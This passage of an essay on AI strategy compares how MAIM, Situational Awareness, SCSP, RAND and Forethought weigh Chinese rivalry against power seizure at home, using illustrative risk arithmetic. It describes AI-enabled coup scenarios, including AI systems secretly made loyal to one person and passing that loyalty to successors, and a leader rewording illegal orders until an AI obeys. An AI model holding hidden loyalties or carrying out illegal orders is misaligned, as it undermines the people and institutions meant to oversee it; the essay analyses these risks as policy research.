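where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from a nuclear war if the strike fails, and I is the cost of launching it. If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success needs a prize of about 12 units. With a 50 percent chance it needs 102, and with a 10 percent chance 910. Hidden submarines keep the chance low, so each side can safely wait.

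In the same model, each country in an AI race has a strong reason to move first, because whoever comes second gets almost nothing, can't retaliate, and suffers along with everyone else if the leader loses control. This conclusion depends on superintelligence overcoming nuclear weapons, so Fearon's objections to that idea apply here too. A country that came second but could still destroy the leader's cities would have much less reason to panic.

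Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that made MAD work, including clear warning of an attack, certainty about who launched it, and weapons that survive to strike back. They think AI lacks some of these and may lack the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of them don't matter, because sabotage can stop a project even if its victim never learns who was responsible, and MAIM doesn't require anyone to retaliate. They say they used the nuclear comparison mainly to explain the idea. MAIM only has to hold for some years, until governments can reach a verifiable agreement, rather than for decades as MAD has.

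MAIM can work differently from mutual assured destruction (MAD). But if it does, the long nuclear peace isn't evidence that MAIM would work, because the threat of retaliation kept that peace.

### One estimate of the odds

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney later estimated a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work roughly as its supporters predict.

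The same numbers imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. So for every three cases in which MAIM's threat works, two end in open confrontation. These numbers are one researcher's guesses, and refusing to back down could mean moving the computers underground rather than going to war.

Delaney separately considers whether MAIM would be good. The answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slower pace would help people learn to control AI, and how a future shared with China compares with one that America dominates. Someone who fears runaway AI most might accept a serious risk of war to slow the race, while those more afraid of the Chinese Communist Party would probably fortify the data centers and keep going.

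### RAND's alternatives

Two of the three RAND critics have since proposed strategies of their own. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, rather than in a leap that would let one country suddenly disarm another. In his view, scientists will still have to test discoveries and companies to manufacture things. If he is right, there will be no single moment when a government has to choose between attacking and submitting.

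He expects a series of separate disasters, such as a terrorist's pathogen, a cyberattack on a power grid or an AI that causes harm by itself. He thinks few of the deliberate attacks would come from other great powers. His strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also show restraint in using its own AI, so that others didn't expect it to subjugate them. It would gather better intelligence on AI in China and elsewhere, and keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind.

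The main part is resilience. Americans would disperse, hide and defend their data centers, and prepare hospitals, utilities and the public to get through disruptions.

Mazarr would protect American data centers so that China had no hope of a successful first strike, while Hendrycks and colleagues want both countries to leave their projects exposed. If superintelligence arrives gradually, Mazarr's plan seems clearly safer. If it arrives quickly, Beijing could face a hidden, well-defended American project and have only missiles to stop it. Mazarr concedes that a single clear threshold could change leaders' calculations, though he thinks his strategy would help absorb the shock.

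He also admits that promises alone would not be enough because there is too little trust. To make a promise more believable, Delaney suggests that the United States could build into its AI a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and have the AI block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. China would need some way to verify this, and Washington might not want to accept such a strict limit on itself.

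Karl Mueller, another of the critics, wrote the AGI Rideout strategy with David Frelinger, drawing on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the American AI industry to be able to withstand attacks and the armed forces to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. Their goal is to keep as many choices open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

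Rideout seems to depend less than Mazarr's plan on AI advancing slowly. But it still requires defenses to keep up, which would be difficult if a rival's AI began producing new weapons every few months.

RAND's Brian Jackson makes a different case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), arguing that it can help a country compete. He starts from sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Power grids, banks and supply chains are already like this, and AI agents will make them faster and less predictable. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

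Jackson therefore subtracts a country's losses from accidents and misuse from its gains. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the leader gains 100 units a year from advanced AI and loses 40 to accidents. A more careful rival starts two years later, gains the same 100 and loses only 20. The rival catches up at the end of the leader's eighth year and is ahead from then on. This assumes that the leader can't use its two-year lead to shut the rival out, so the example fails if a first-mover advantage is decisive. Jackson is mainly concerned with futures between extreme abundance and human extinction, and within that range his argument is a good reason not to panic about coming second.

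None of these proposals would do much to stop a lab from building something it couldn't control. Rideout explicitly leaves the pace of AI alone, and a country can't recover from a disaster that kills everyone. MAIM is at least meant to slow the most dangerous projects, though by threatening to attack them.

### Whom MAIM guards against

RAND's alternatives put less weight on China than Aschenbrenner does, and more on accidents and misuse. MAIM is about states, but it applies to all of them in the same way. If an elected American president began an intelligence recursion, China could justify sabotaging it by the same reasoning that would justify the United States sabotaging a Chinese one. Hendrycks and Khoja say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and they make no exception for democracies.

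Americans don't always hear MAIM presented as a threat that works in both directions. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes it as a way to maintain strategic advantage and restrict rivals' ambitions. The article also states that other countries wouldn't stand by while the United States gained a monopoly. An American official could easily adopt the part about restraining China and forget that MAIM restrains the United States too.

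MAIM also does not deter someone who seizes power inside a country without alarming its rivals. Suppose an American president used AI to watch opponents, replace disloyal officials and ignore the courts, and promised to leave China alone. He might need only the AI models already on sale. The 27 units of expected loss that gave China a reason to act would shrink to almost nothing, and some officials in Beijing might welcome a weaker, more divided America. Foreign sabotage would be a bad remedy anyway, because it would give him an excuse to claim emergency powers.

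MAIM might incidentally help a little against a would-be dictator in the United States. If it delayed superintelligence everywhere, it would also delay his use of it. If he later tried to dominate other countries, they would have their usual reasons to stop him. Until then, he could even welcome foreign inspectors, who would count the chips, find no intelligence recursion and correctly report that the United States was complying with the agreement.

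## Company heads, presidents and governments at home

When Aschenbrenner worries about a seizure of power inside the United States, he has a company head in mind. In the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on The Project, he writes that if private labs develop superintelligence, a chief executive might plausibly be able to "literally coup the US government". He adds in a footnote that the executive wouldn't need his employees' help, because AI would have taken over most of their jobs.

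He uses this danger to argue for state control. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal, or a nonprofit board that could vote to seize it. He also worries about ordinary employees, because the labs have so few internal controls that an unvetted employee could misuse a system unnoticed. Americans decided long ago that an elected government should control the military, and he expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon, at least at first. He thinks the radical proposal is to leave it to companies and hope that their heads become benevolent dictators.

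He also points out that the labs' special arrangements for governing themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI, whose nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave unless he came back and the board resigned. If AI did the company's work, employees would have no such leverage, so a future board might find it easier to remove its chief executive. But the employees couldn't restrain him either, and he might be the one giving the AI its orders.

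### What Aschenbrenner trusts

Aschenbrenner calls his case for the government Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-standing institutions more than schemes that looked good in theory. The Constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American governments. He writes that the armed forces could already take over the country or kill almost every civilian in it, and that nobody thinks private companies should have nuclear arsenals in response. He considers it a great achievement of civilization that governments have the biggest guns, because people can then settle disputes in court.

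Eighty years without a nuclear-armed coup in Washington are poor evidence that American institutions could restrain someone who controlled superintelligence. A warhead would be little help to a president who had lost an election and wanted to stay in office. He would need people to arrest judges, guard ballots and break up demonstrations, and many of them might refuse, whereas superintelligence could do those jobs for him.

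Aschenbrenner proposes some safeguards. Senate confirmation of key officials would make The Project less secret than the Manhattan Project, whose details even Vice President Harry Truman learned only after he became president. He thinks democratic allies would provide a further check. But he admits that "scarcely any attention" has gone into working out what a sane chain of command would look like.

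Yet he says the country will need the government to take charge "regardless of the Administration", and he would accept that before anyone had designed the checks.

### A key for every citizen

Hendrycks and colleagues reject nationalization. They compare low, medium and high degrees of control over several aspects of AI and always recommend the medium one. For domestic AI, that means light legislation, such as mandatory testing and clearer liability. Their warning about AI surveillance and totalitarian rule also applies to any country with a strategic monopoly. They expect a regime with such a monopoly to transform "governance at home" as well as its influence abroad.

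Hendrycks and colleagues' most original safeguard is in a passage about unemployment. If AI takes over most work, the owners of data centers could end up with most of the income. A government could tax AI services and share out the money, but a later government could stop paying. The paper therefore suggests distributing power as well as wealth. Each citizen would get a unique key tied to a portion of the country's compute, and only that citizen could activate the portion or lease it to someone else. Workers have influence today partly because they can strike, and the keys would let them withhold compute instead of labor.

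Each American's share would be small. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is equivalent to 23 million H100 chips, or about one for every fifteen of the country's roughly 340 million people. But if half the country refused to activate their keys, half of those chips would stop running.

The keys would restrain a government only if it couldn't get around them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose similar locks to keep smuggled chips from working, and they admit that those wouldn't be perfect. Imperfect locks are still useful against smugglers, but a president with physical access to the data centers, and perhaps the chipmakers' cooperation, would be much harder to keep out. The armed forces would probably also demand chips that civilians couldn't switch off. If they got them, a strike could stop the economy but not military drones.

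People might also give up their power for little money. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs for very little, and a few investors built up large stakes. A lease is safer than a sale because the citizen eventually gets the key back, though someone who has lost his job to AI may have to keep renewing the lease.

The keys are meant to temper the concentration of "wealth and authority" that automation could bring. Hendrycks and colleagues don't present them as a defense against a coup, and their summary of threats and responses doesn't list a seizure of power at home. It lists six threats: the shifting basis of economic power, superweapons, terrorism, unleashed AI agents, the gradual erosion of human control, and a runaway intelligence recursion. Erosion of control comes closest to a seizure of power, but in that case power passes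 to machines through many small and apparently sensible decisions.

### What SCSP and RAND leave out

SCSP's memo doesn't discuss the abuse of AI by Americans in power. It mentions automated propaganda aimed at American citizens, but only propaganda "from rival nations". It recommends that Washington settle what the government and private companies should each do in developing AGI. The aims are to protect national security and encourage innovation, and they don't include protecting citizens from whoever ends up in charge.

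None of the five problems in Mitre's RAND paper covers this subject either. A later RAND paper on common ground in AGI strategy comes closer, with its condition that people keep meaningful agency alongside AI. A dictatorship run by machines would violate that condition, but so would many other outcomes.

### Designing the chain of command

Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year studying how a national superintelligence project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers. Most of their report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, is about keeping China out of American data centers and labs. But they also list oversight as one of the project's four main challenges, and they argue that a project that did everything else right would still fail if the people in control used their power to undermine American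 ideals.

Harris and Harris worry about both companies and officials. One researcher described the head of a leading lab, whom they don't name, as a power-hungry liar. Most of the others they asked about him broadly agreed, though readers can't check these anonymous judgments. Harris and Harris say the real problem is larger than one executive's character, because a political appointee with a four-year term could also end up with more power than any leader in history, though nobody had chosen him with that in mind.

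Checks take time to build and slow a project down. They also give more people access to its secrets, which is why Harris and Harris expect the group in control to stay small, even though a small group is easier to corrupt. Harris and Harris want the checks in place from the beginning, because once a superintelligence exists and its owners can control it, there may be no time to argue about who commands the owners.

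One proposal for controlling a superintelligence starts from the nuclear chain of command. Some urgent decisions could go to people on the spot, within narrow limits, while others would need approval from someone answerable to voters. The designers would have to decide how many people must approve a major decision and how to remove someone whom a foreign power has compromised. They would also need a way to check what people ask the AI to do, because someone instructing a superintelligence could ask for almost anything, while a missile crew can do little more than choose whether to launch and where to aim.

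The nuclear command system is a good model for stopping a rogue officer but not a rogue president, who can order a launch on his own authority. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. A superintelligence project that copied this system would lack a check on the president, which is the check it would need most.

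Some of the other proposals would help more. Overseers would talk directly to the project's researchers, because some labs now use their policy teams to filter what the government hears. Researchers would be required to report problems and legally protected when they did. Nobody would be allowed to use an especially persuasive AI alone. The project would need a way to halt development if its oversight was at serious risk of failing. Harris and Harris would limit the government to supervision, partly because most of the specialists they consulted, including some officials, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day.

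They still rank China first. They write that anyone who cares most about the concentration of power should fear a superintelligence under the Chinese Communist Party above all, because it would have no democratic checks. They add that an American project would have such checks only if Americans built them in.

### People who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought ten months after Aschenbrenner's essays, is the most direct challenge to his trust in American institutions. It argues that checks on rulers work largely because rulers need help from other people, who can refuse it.

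In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon told him to drag the lawmakers out and that he disobeyed. Within three hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law.

The United States had a quieter case in 1973, when Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson had promised the Senate before his confirmation that he would protect the prosecutor's independence, so he refused and resigned. His deputy also refused. The third man in line carried out the order, but the uproar forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office the next summer. Aschenbrenner could fairly cite this in favor of Senate confirmation, but the check worked because the order had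 to go through people with consciences and reputations.

Obedient AI would remove a coup plotter's need for many people's cooperation. Suppose a coup requires 20 commanders, each 90 percent likely to obey and each deciding independently. The chance that all of them obey is only about 12 percent. If one equally obedient AI model commands all 20 units, the chance is 90 percent. In practice, each officer's decision depends partly on what the others are expected to do, so plotters try to make success look inevitable. Forethought points out that someone who controlled the AI advising the whole officer corps could have it tell every officer at once that the coup had already succeeded.

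The plotters also wouldn't need to automate the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and in some of them the plotters had only a few battalions but kept the rest of the army from intervening.

Aschenbrenner applies this reasoning to companies, where he expects automation to free a chief executive from depending on his staff, and to foreign dictators with robot armies. But he still counts generals who refuse illegal orders as a restraint on the American government. Their refusal would matter much less if the president could give orders to the machines directly.

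Forethought describes three ways AI could make a coup easier:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to them.
- The head of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty to himself. Each generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next, until the armed forces were using it.
- A few people could keep the strongest AI for hacking, weapons design or political strategy to themselves.

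AI systems could become openly loyal to a leader without anyone plotting a coup. Forethought imagines a military crisis in which generals are rushing to buy robot soldiers and the president argues that the robots should obey him as commander in chief. The builders train them to follow both the law and the president, without making clear which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will therefore sometimes obey illegal orders from the president.

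The legal guidelines that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for AI agents would have a similar problem. Under them, an agent should stay within the spirit of the law and be loyal to its principal, the person or organization it works for. A shopper's assistant has a clear principal, but an agent at the Treasury might owe its loyalty to the president, the secretary or the public, who can want very different things.

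AI could also weaken a democracy without the use of soldiers. Governments rarely enforce every law against everyone, because they don't have the staff. With cheap AI workers, a president could investigate every opponent for every minor offense and leave his friends alone. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, he would also have less need to keep ordinary taxpayers prosperous, as in some countries that depend on oil revenue.

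Forethought's worst cases assume AI far better than what existed in April 2025, able to outdo the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design. AI systems' open or secret loyalties also become much more dangerous once AI is used throughout the government and the armed forces. The argument is therefore about what to build into those systems before anyone depends on them, and it doesn't show that a coup is near.

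Forethought describes a scenario that raises a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. The director of a national project much like the one Aschenbrenner proposes replaces its researchers with AI that answers only to him, then makes every new system secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director's combat robots surround the White House. Merging the labs would have removed the rivals capable of finding the secret loyalties and left the armed forces with no other supplier. The merger would protect the country from several ambitious chief executives, but it would also create one position with more power than any of them had.

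Forethought acknowledges that a single project might reduce racing between labs and make theft harder, but it recommends avoiding centralization unless other dangers make it necessary. If they do, it wants courts, legislators and ideally allied governments to oversee the project, and several companies to sell access to the project's AI.

### Models the public can't use

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at hacking. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations to help them repair their software. Epoch AI later judged that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. In June the public got a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

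For about two months, Anthropic decided who could use an AI model that was one of the most powerful hacking tools in the world. It shared the model first with people who protect critical systems, which is almost exactly what Forethought recommends. Many organizations had access, so the arrangement was far from a monopoly. But it depended on the judgment of Anthropic's leaders, and a company with worse intentions could have kept the model to itself.

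The gap between public and private models may have grown since. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios in November, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have models far stronger than the ones they sell. Many employees no longer believe their company can safely release its strongest models, and some staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

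A lab that withholds a dangerous model protects the public from criminals, but it could also end up with the exclusive access that Forethought fears. However, more than two dozen people talked to a reporter, so knowledge of these models has clearly spread well beyond a few executives, and employees who are frightened enough still tell outsiders. So far the evidence shows power concentrating in a few companies much more than in a few people within them.

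Automation could change that. Harris and Harris heard from lab insiders that AI had written as much as half of their companies' code by February 2025, and Anthropic reported in a securities filing that the figure for its own code passed 90 percent in September 2026. Engineers still direct and review the work. If AI took over those jobs too, fewer people would be left to notice an order to build in a secret loyalty.

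The government has been slow to understand what the AI companies are doing. According to the AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, only a handful of people across all three branches understood it in 2025. The June executive order encourages early access to new models, which helps officials monitor the labs but doesn't cover models that a lab never releases. This access also won't help Congress or the courts monitor the president unless they get it too.

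### Machines that can refuse

The best reply to Forethought is that designers choose how obedient an AI is. An AI soldier could be better than a human one at refusing illegal orders, because it has no family for the secret police to threaten and no career to lose. In Beijing in 1989, one general refused to march on the protesters, but others took his place. If every unit had run the same model and it had refused, the crackdown would have failed.

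AI could also strengthen the institutions that Aschenbrenner trusts. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher argues that new laws alone couldn't restrain an executive branch that has superintelligence, but that legislators and judges could use AI to oversee that branch on a much larger scale, with people still in charge. For example, a congressional committee could use AI to read every contract the Pentagon signs.

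Forethought largely agrees that the danger is manageable. It wants developers to train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. It suggests that autonomous weapons might be barred from firing on a country's own citizens. No one person would command enough of these weapons to stage a coup, several companies would supply them, and people would have an off switch that worked without the AI's cooperation. Forethought thinks this work could make the risk very low if it starts early enough.

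The hardest part is deciding what the AI should do when people disagree about the law. If it obeys the president, he can stage a coup, and if it always defers to the Supreme Court, the justices can. Today everyone would ignore a court that declared itself the government, but an AI trained to accept every ruling might not. If the AI relies on its own reading of the Constitution, a clever lawyer, perhaps helped by another AI, may find an argument that persuades it.

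A president could also keep rewording an illegal order until an AI obeyed. If the AI refused 999 times out of 1,000, he would have an even chance of success after about 700 attempts. He might not get a second attempt with human officers, because the first one he asked could call a journalist. Forethought therefore wants AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. But a president might be able to order the builders to remove that feature, which is one reason to have several suppliers and to let outsiders inspect what they build. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that the merger Aschenbrenner expected hadn't happened by May 2026. That month the Pentagon signed up eight AI companies. For now the country has the variety of suppliers that Forethought recommends, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

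Aschenbrenner could adopt most of these safeguards without giving up The Project. They are compatible with his argument that someone has to control superintelligence and that an elected government is a better choice than a chief executive whose board can't fire him. But they would make The Project slower and less secret, which matters to him because he thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war and that Chinese spies are already in the labs. An inspector from the opposition party who can see everything The Project does would help protect Americans from its director, but would also give Beijing one more person to try to recruit.

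## Why foreign intent and regime type outweigh danger at home

The five tests for reading a ranking give a fairly clear result for three of the four strategies.

| Test | Situational Awareness | SCSP | Hendrycks and colleagues | Mitre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors named | China above all, then small hostile states, terrorists and company heads | China and "rival nations" | Rival states, rogue actors, uncontrolled AI | China, once |
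| Gravest harm | Permanent dictatorship; mass death | Losing the lead to China | Losing control of AI for good | Several, in no order |
| Remedy | An American lead, secure labs, The Project | Crash programs, options for attack | Deterrence for states, denial for rogue actors | General preparation |
| Who acts | The US government, with allies | The president and his staff | Governments, including rivals | The US government |
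| Risk accepted | Attack by China; concentrated power at home | Concentrated power in the White House | Sabotage that might escalate; some Chinese theft | Unclear |
| Implied order | China, rogue actors, company heads, the US government | China, with nobody else close | Any state that seeks a monopoly and the runaway AI it might cause, then rogue actors, then abuse at home | None |
| Basis | China's place stated, the rest inferred | China's place stated, the rest inferred from silence | Inferred | Unclear |

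Aschenbrenner says outright that the United States must win, but the lower places in his ranking must be inferred. Company heads rank above the government as a threat because he proposes The Project partly to restrain them, while he mostly trusts the officials who would run it. He lists "turbulent international (and national) power struggles" among the threats that superintelligence would have to help the country survive, mentioning the national ones only in parentheses.

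SCSP focuses on China even when discussing risks that other authors associate with terrorists. For example, it wants a policy on open-source models because "rival nations" could easily turn them into weapons.

The order in *Superintelligence Strategy* is harder to work out because the paper presents three threats side by side. One clue is that Hendrycks and colleagues call deterrence their principal idea and tell readers they can skip from there to the conclusion. Another is an appendix suggesting that governments measure how many advanced chips are in unknown locations, how many attempts it takes to get past a model's safeguards, what share of chips is made domestically, and how much risk of killing everyone a project is willing to accept. A country could do well on all of these measures even if its president took sole control of its AI.

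Hendrycks and colleagues do propose some protection for citizens. Besides giving each person a key to some of the country's compute, they suggest training AI on the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which would debate and vote on what the AI should value. That could restrain a president if he couldn't choose the assembly or retrain the AI afterward. But they attribute the fear that chip controls would concentrate power to people who want no restrictions on AI, and they dismiss those people's strategy as neither credible nor coherent.

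### Checks at home and none abroad

The most important reason for putting China first is Aschenbrenner's doubt that anything could restrain Beijing the way courts, laws and officers who can refuse an order restrain American leaders. He also calls the hope for a safety treaty with China "fanciful".

Aschenbrenner makes a good argument that an AI treaty would be less stable than nuclear arms control was. In the 1980s the superpowers could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each would still have thousands of weapons, so a government that cheated and built some more would have gained little. But if a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, a government that secretly broke a treaty might win before anyone could respond. He cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of battle fleets, as a case in which disarmament during rapid change made the world less stable.

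But the same argument applies at home. A constitution is also an agreement, and it works only if other people notice a violation and can still do something about it. If a lead of a few months would be enough to defeat China's spies and armed forces, it would probably also be enough to let the director of The Project keep its best system for himself despite oversight by a Senate committee.

The United States can put inspectors in its own data centers without asking Beijing, so domestic rules could be much easier to enforce than a treaty. But someone would have to appoint the inspectors, give them access and protect them from dismissal before the system was ready. The argument supports trusting the checks a country has actually built for AI, and Aschenbrenner admits that almost nobody has worked on those.

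In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio gives a reason to doubt that the old checks will be enough. He argues that modern democracy developed alongside technologies such as newspapers and the post, when no single person could easily defeat a majority that could communicate and organize. The first superintelligence could change that, whichever country built it.

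Rival states also face some restraints. China has to consider American nuclear weapons, and Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on the idea that the threat of sabotage can restrain any government.

### Permanence and haste

Aschenbrenner's second reason is that a dictator with superintelligence might never fall, and he adds that authoritarian rule, mostly by monarchs, has been by far the most common political system in history. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74 percent of the world's people living in the autocracies. If freedom is that unusual, Americans have as much reason to worry about losing theirs to their own rulers, which is how most countries have lost it, as to a foreign power.

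Bengio offers another argument against a dictatorship building superintelligence first. Totalitarian regimes are bad at correcting their mistakes, so they might let a rogue AI emerge by accident. Soviet officials, for example, hid a dangerous flaw in the Chernobyl reactor's design from its operators. This is a reason to care about China's political system even if Beijing has no wish to rule the world. The argument favors an American project less if that project is closed, because a few hundred researchers at a secret site, monitored and with limits on their freedom to leave, might also hesitate to report bad news.

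SCSP and Aschenbrenner both think there is little time. SCSP complains that the United States organized for cyberwarfare too late. The Reagan administration was thinking about cyber attack and defense in 1984, but the Pentagon didn't create Cyber Command until 2009. Aschenbrenner notes that 2027, his rough date for AGI, is also the year by which some analysts expect China to be ready to invade Taiwan.

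Neither explains why haste should make abuse at home a lower priority. The most likely reason is that checks slow a project down, and if China might win next year, delay seems the more urgent danger. But Bengio thinks the legal and institutional changes needed to prevent abuse could take years. He wants them to cover abuse by any individual, company or government, "up to and including a self-coup", in which a sitting leader seizes powers the law doesn't give him. If the changes do take years, a short deadline is a reason to start on them first.

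Elections might not come soon enough to help. On Aschenbrenner's schedule, Americans would elect a president only once between the start of The Project and the arrival of superintelligence. That election would be in November 2028, when the most important facts about the project would probably be secret.

### Agencies that look outward

The strategies don't state the next two reasons, but the settings they are written for make both likely. One is that security agencies exist mainly to deal with foreigners. RAND's exercises on the arrival of AGI simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. Predd and colleagues describe each scenario as an acute crisis for American national or economic security. The real committee includes the secretaries of state and defense but no judge or opposition leader. Its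 members are likely to ask what China will do next and much less likely to ask whether the president should have less power.

There is good reason for this arrangement, since security agencies can abuse their power when they look for threats at home. The 1947 law that created the CIA denied it police powers and any role in internal security, and an 1878 law limits the army's power to enforce the law within the country. When the FBI treated Martin Luther King Jr. as a threat in the 1960s, it bugged his hotel rooms and tried to ruin him. A Pentagon strategy that ranked American politicians by how dangerous they were would itself be alarming.

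So it would be a mistake to ask the Pentagon to fill the gap. Congress, the courts and independent inspectors are the obvious bodies to guard against a takeover at home, but they aren't the main audience for superintelligence strategies. When Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a "national security lens" is the most effective way to look at AI, they are also choosing which institutions will assess it.

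The focus on foreign threats predates all four documents. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a strategy that SCSP published in May 2024, a month before Aschenbrenner's essays. The post suggests that mainstream discussions of technology and security were already moving toward Aschenbrenner's views. Many of the people he may have persuaded about superintelligence already saw China as a threat.

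The other unstated reason is that these papers are meant to get the government to act. SCSP's memo to the incoming administration gives its aim as "U.S. domination of the AGI Presidency". It would have been awkward for a memo requesting several Manhattan Projects to warn that the president-elect might misuse them.

Tact doesn't fully explain this ranking. Bengio wrote his paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, a policy program that published it in a collection on national security. He lists four threats: adversaries with AI, damage to democratic processes, damage to the rule of law, and rogue AI. He warns that racing to beat adversaries could "greatly increase" the other three, and that governments must deal with all four together. So writers can tell security officials that their own side might be dangerous. Aschenbrenner, who wrote for the general public, had even less need to be tactful.

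Forethought argues, without accusing anyone, that powerful people should support safeguards because none of them knows who will end up in control. For example, a president who trusts himself completely may still worry about his successor.

### An illustrative model

A simple model can help show how much depends on trust in the American government. It measures the danger from each side in this way:

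Danger = chance of being first × chance of then seizing lasting control

For China, the second factor is the chance that its leaders would use superintelligence to gain lasting control over other countries. For an American project, it is the chance that a president, director or company head would use superintelligence to gain lasting control at home, and perhaps abroad. The numbers are only illustrations.

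| Builder | Chance of being first | Chance of then seizing lasting control | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| American project | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

On these numbers, China is three times as dangerous as the American project, even though the American project is four times as likely to reach superintelligence first. Someone who holds these beliefs is right to rank China as the top threat.

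The two dangers become equal if the American chance of misuse rises from 0.05 to 0.15, since 0.8 × 0.15 is also 0.12. An American project would still be only a quarter as likely as China to abuse its power. If a shortage of chips lowers China's chance of being first to 0.05, the dangers are equal when the American chance of misuse is about 0.03. The next table gives the break-even point for other combinations.

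| China's chance of being first | If China's chance of seizing control is 0.3 | If it is 0.6 | If it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

China's chance of building superintelligence first matters more than most arguments about its character imply. If China has a one-in-twenty chance of winning and an American project has a one-in-twenty chance of going bad, then even someone who is 90 percent sure that a victorious Party would try to rule the world, and succeed, should worry about Washington as much as Beijing.

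Suppose a national project halves China's chance of being first, from 0.2 to 0.1, but concentrates so much power that the chance of misuse if America wins rises from 0.05 to 0.12. The danger from China falls from 0.12 to 0.06. The danger at home rises from 0.04 to 0.108, because the American project is now more likely both to win and to misuse its power. The total danger rises slightly, from 0.16 to 0.168. To reduce the total, the project would have to keep the chance of misuse below about 0.11.

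If China's chance of winning started at only 0.05, a much smaller rise in the American chance of misuse would outweigh the benefit of a project that halved China's chance. The total danger would increase if the project raised the American chance of misuse from 0.05 to anything above about 0.064.

Aschenbrenner could accept this arithmetic but reject the numbers used in it. He thinks company heads are more dangerous than officials, so a national project would make misuse less likely. If separate companies had a 0.1 chance of producing a dictator and The Project had 0.05, the total danger would fall from 0.2 to 0.105. Forethought, however, thinks the risk of a coup is significantly higher when only one project is building the most advanced AI. They disagree about whether merging the labs would raise or lower the chance of misuse, and no evidence about Beijing would settle that.

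Other disputes concern different parts of the model. People who study Chinese chip production mostly disagree about the 0.2. James Fearon's doubts about AI overcoming nuclear weapons bear on the 0.6. If his doubts are justified and that number should be 0.1, the danger from China drops to 0.02, half the unchanged danger from an American project.

The two dangers also aren't independent, so a fixed estimate of the American one is hard to defend. Bengio expects people tempted to use superintelligence for themselves to justify it by the fear that an opponent will do so first. Forethought likewise suggests that someone might seize power in the belief that the alternative was a catastrophe, and that such people may start out wanting only a little more power. A president convinced that losing to China means permanent tyranny has a ready justification for ignoring a judge who tries to slow the project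 down, so a strategy that frightens him into racing may also increase the danger at home.

The model omits war and runaway AI, which are the main worries in *Superintelligence Strategy*. It also treats both kinds of dictatorship as equally bad. Treating Chinese rule as twice as bad would double the break-even point to 0.3. Finally, the model counts only the country that comes first. A president could use much weaker AI against his own citizens even if his country came second, so the model understates the danger at home.

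### Whether 5 percent is too low

None of the four documents estimates the chance of misuse at home, and leaving it out of a plan amounts to assuming it is near zero. Forethought doesn't estimate it either, since it makes no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power, but history offers some rough guidance.

Nobody has overthrown the American constitutional order in the 237 years since 1789. A rule of thumb that goes back to Laplace for estimating the chance of something that has never happened is to add one to the number of events and two to the number of trials, then divide the first by the second. That gives 1 in 239, or about 0.4 percent a year and 4 percent over a decade, so 0.05 isn't an absurd guess. But 237 years without an overthrow are also consistent with an annual risk as high as 1.3 percent, or about 12 percent over a decade.

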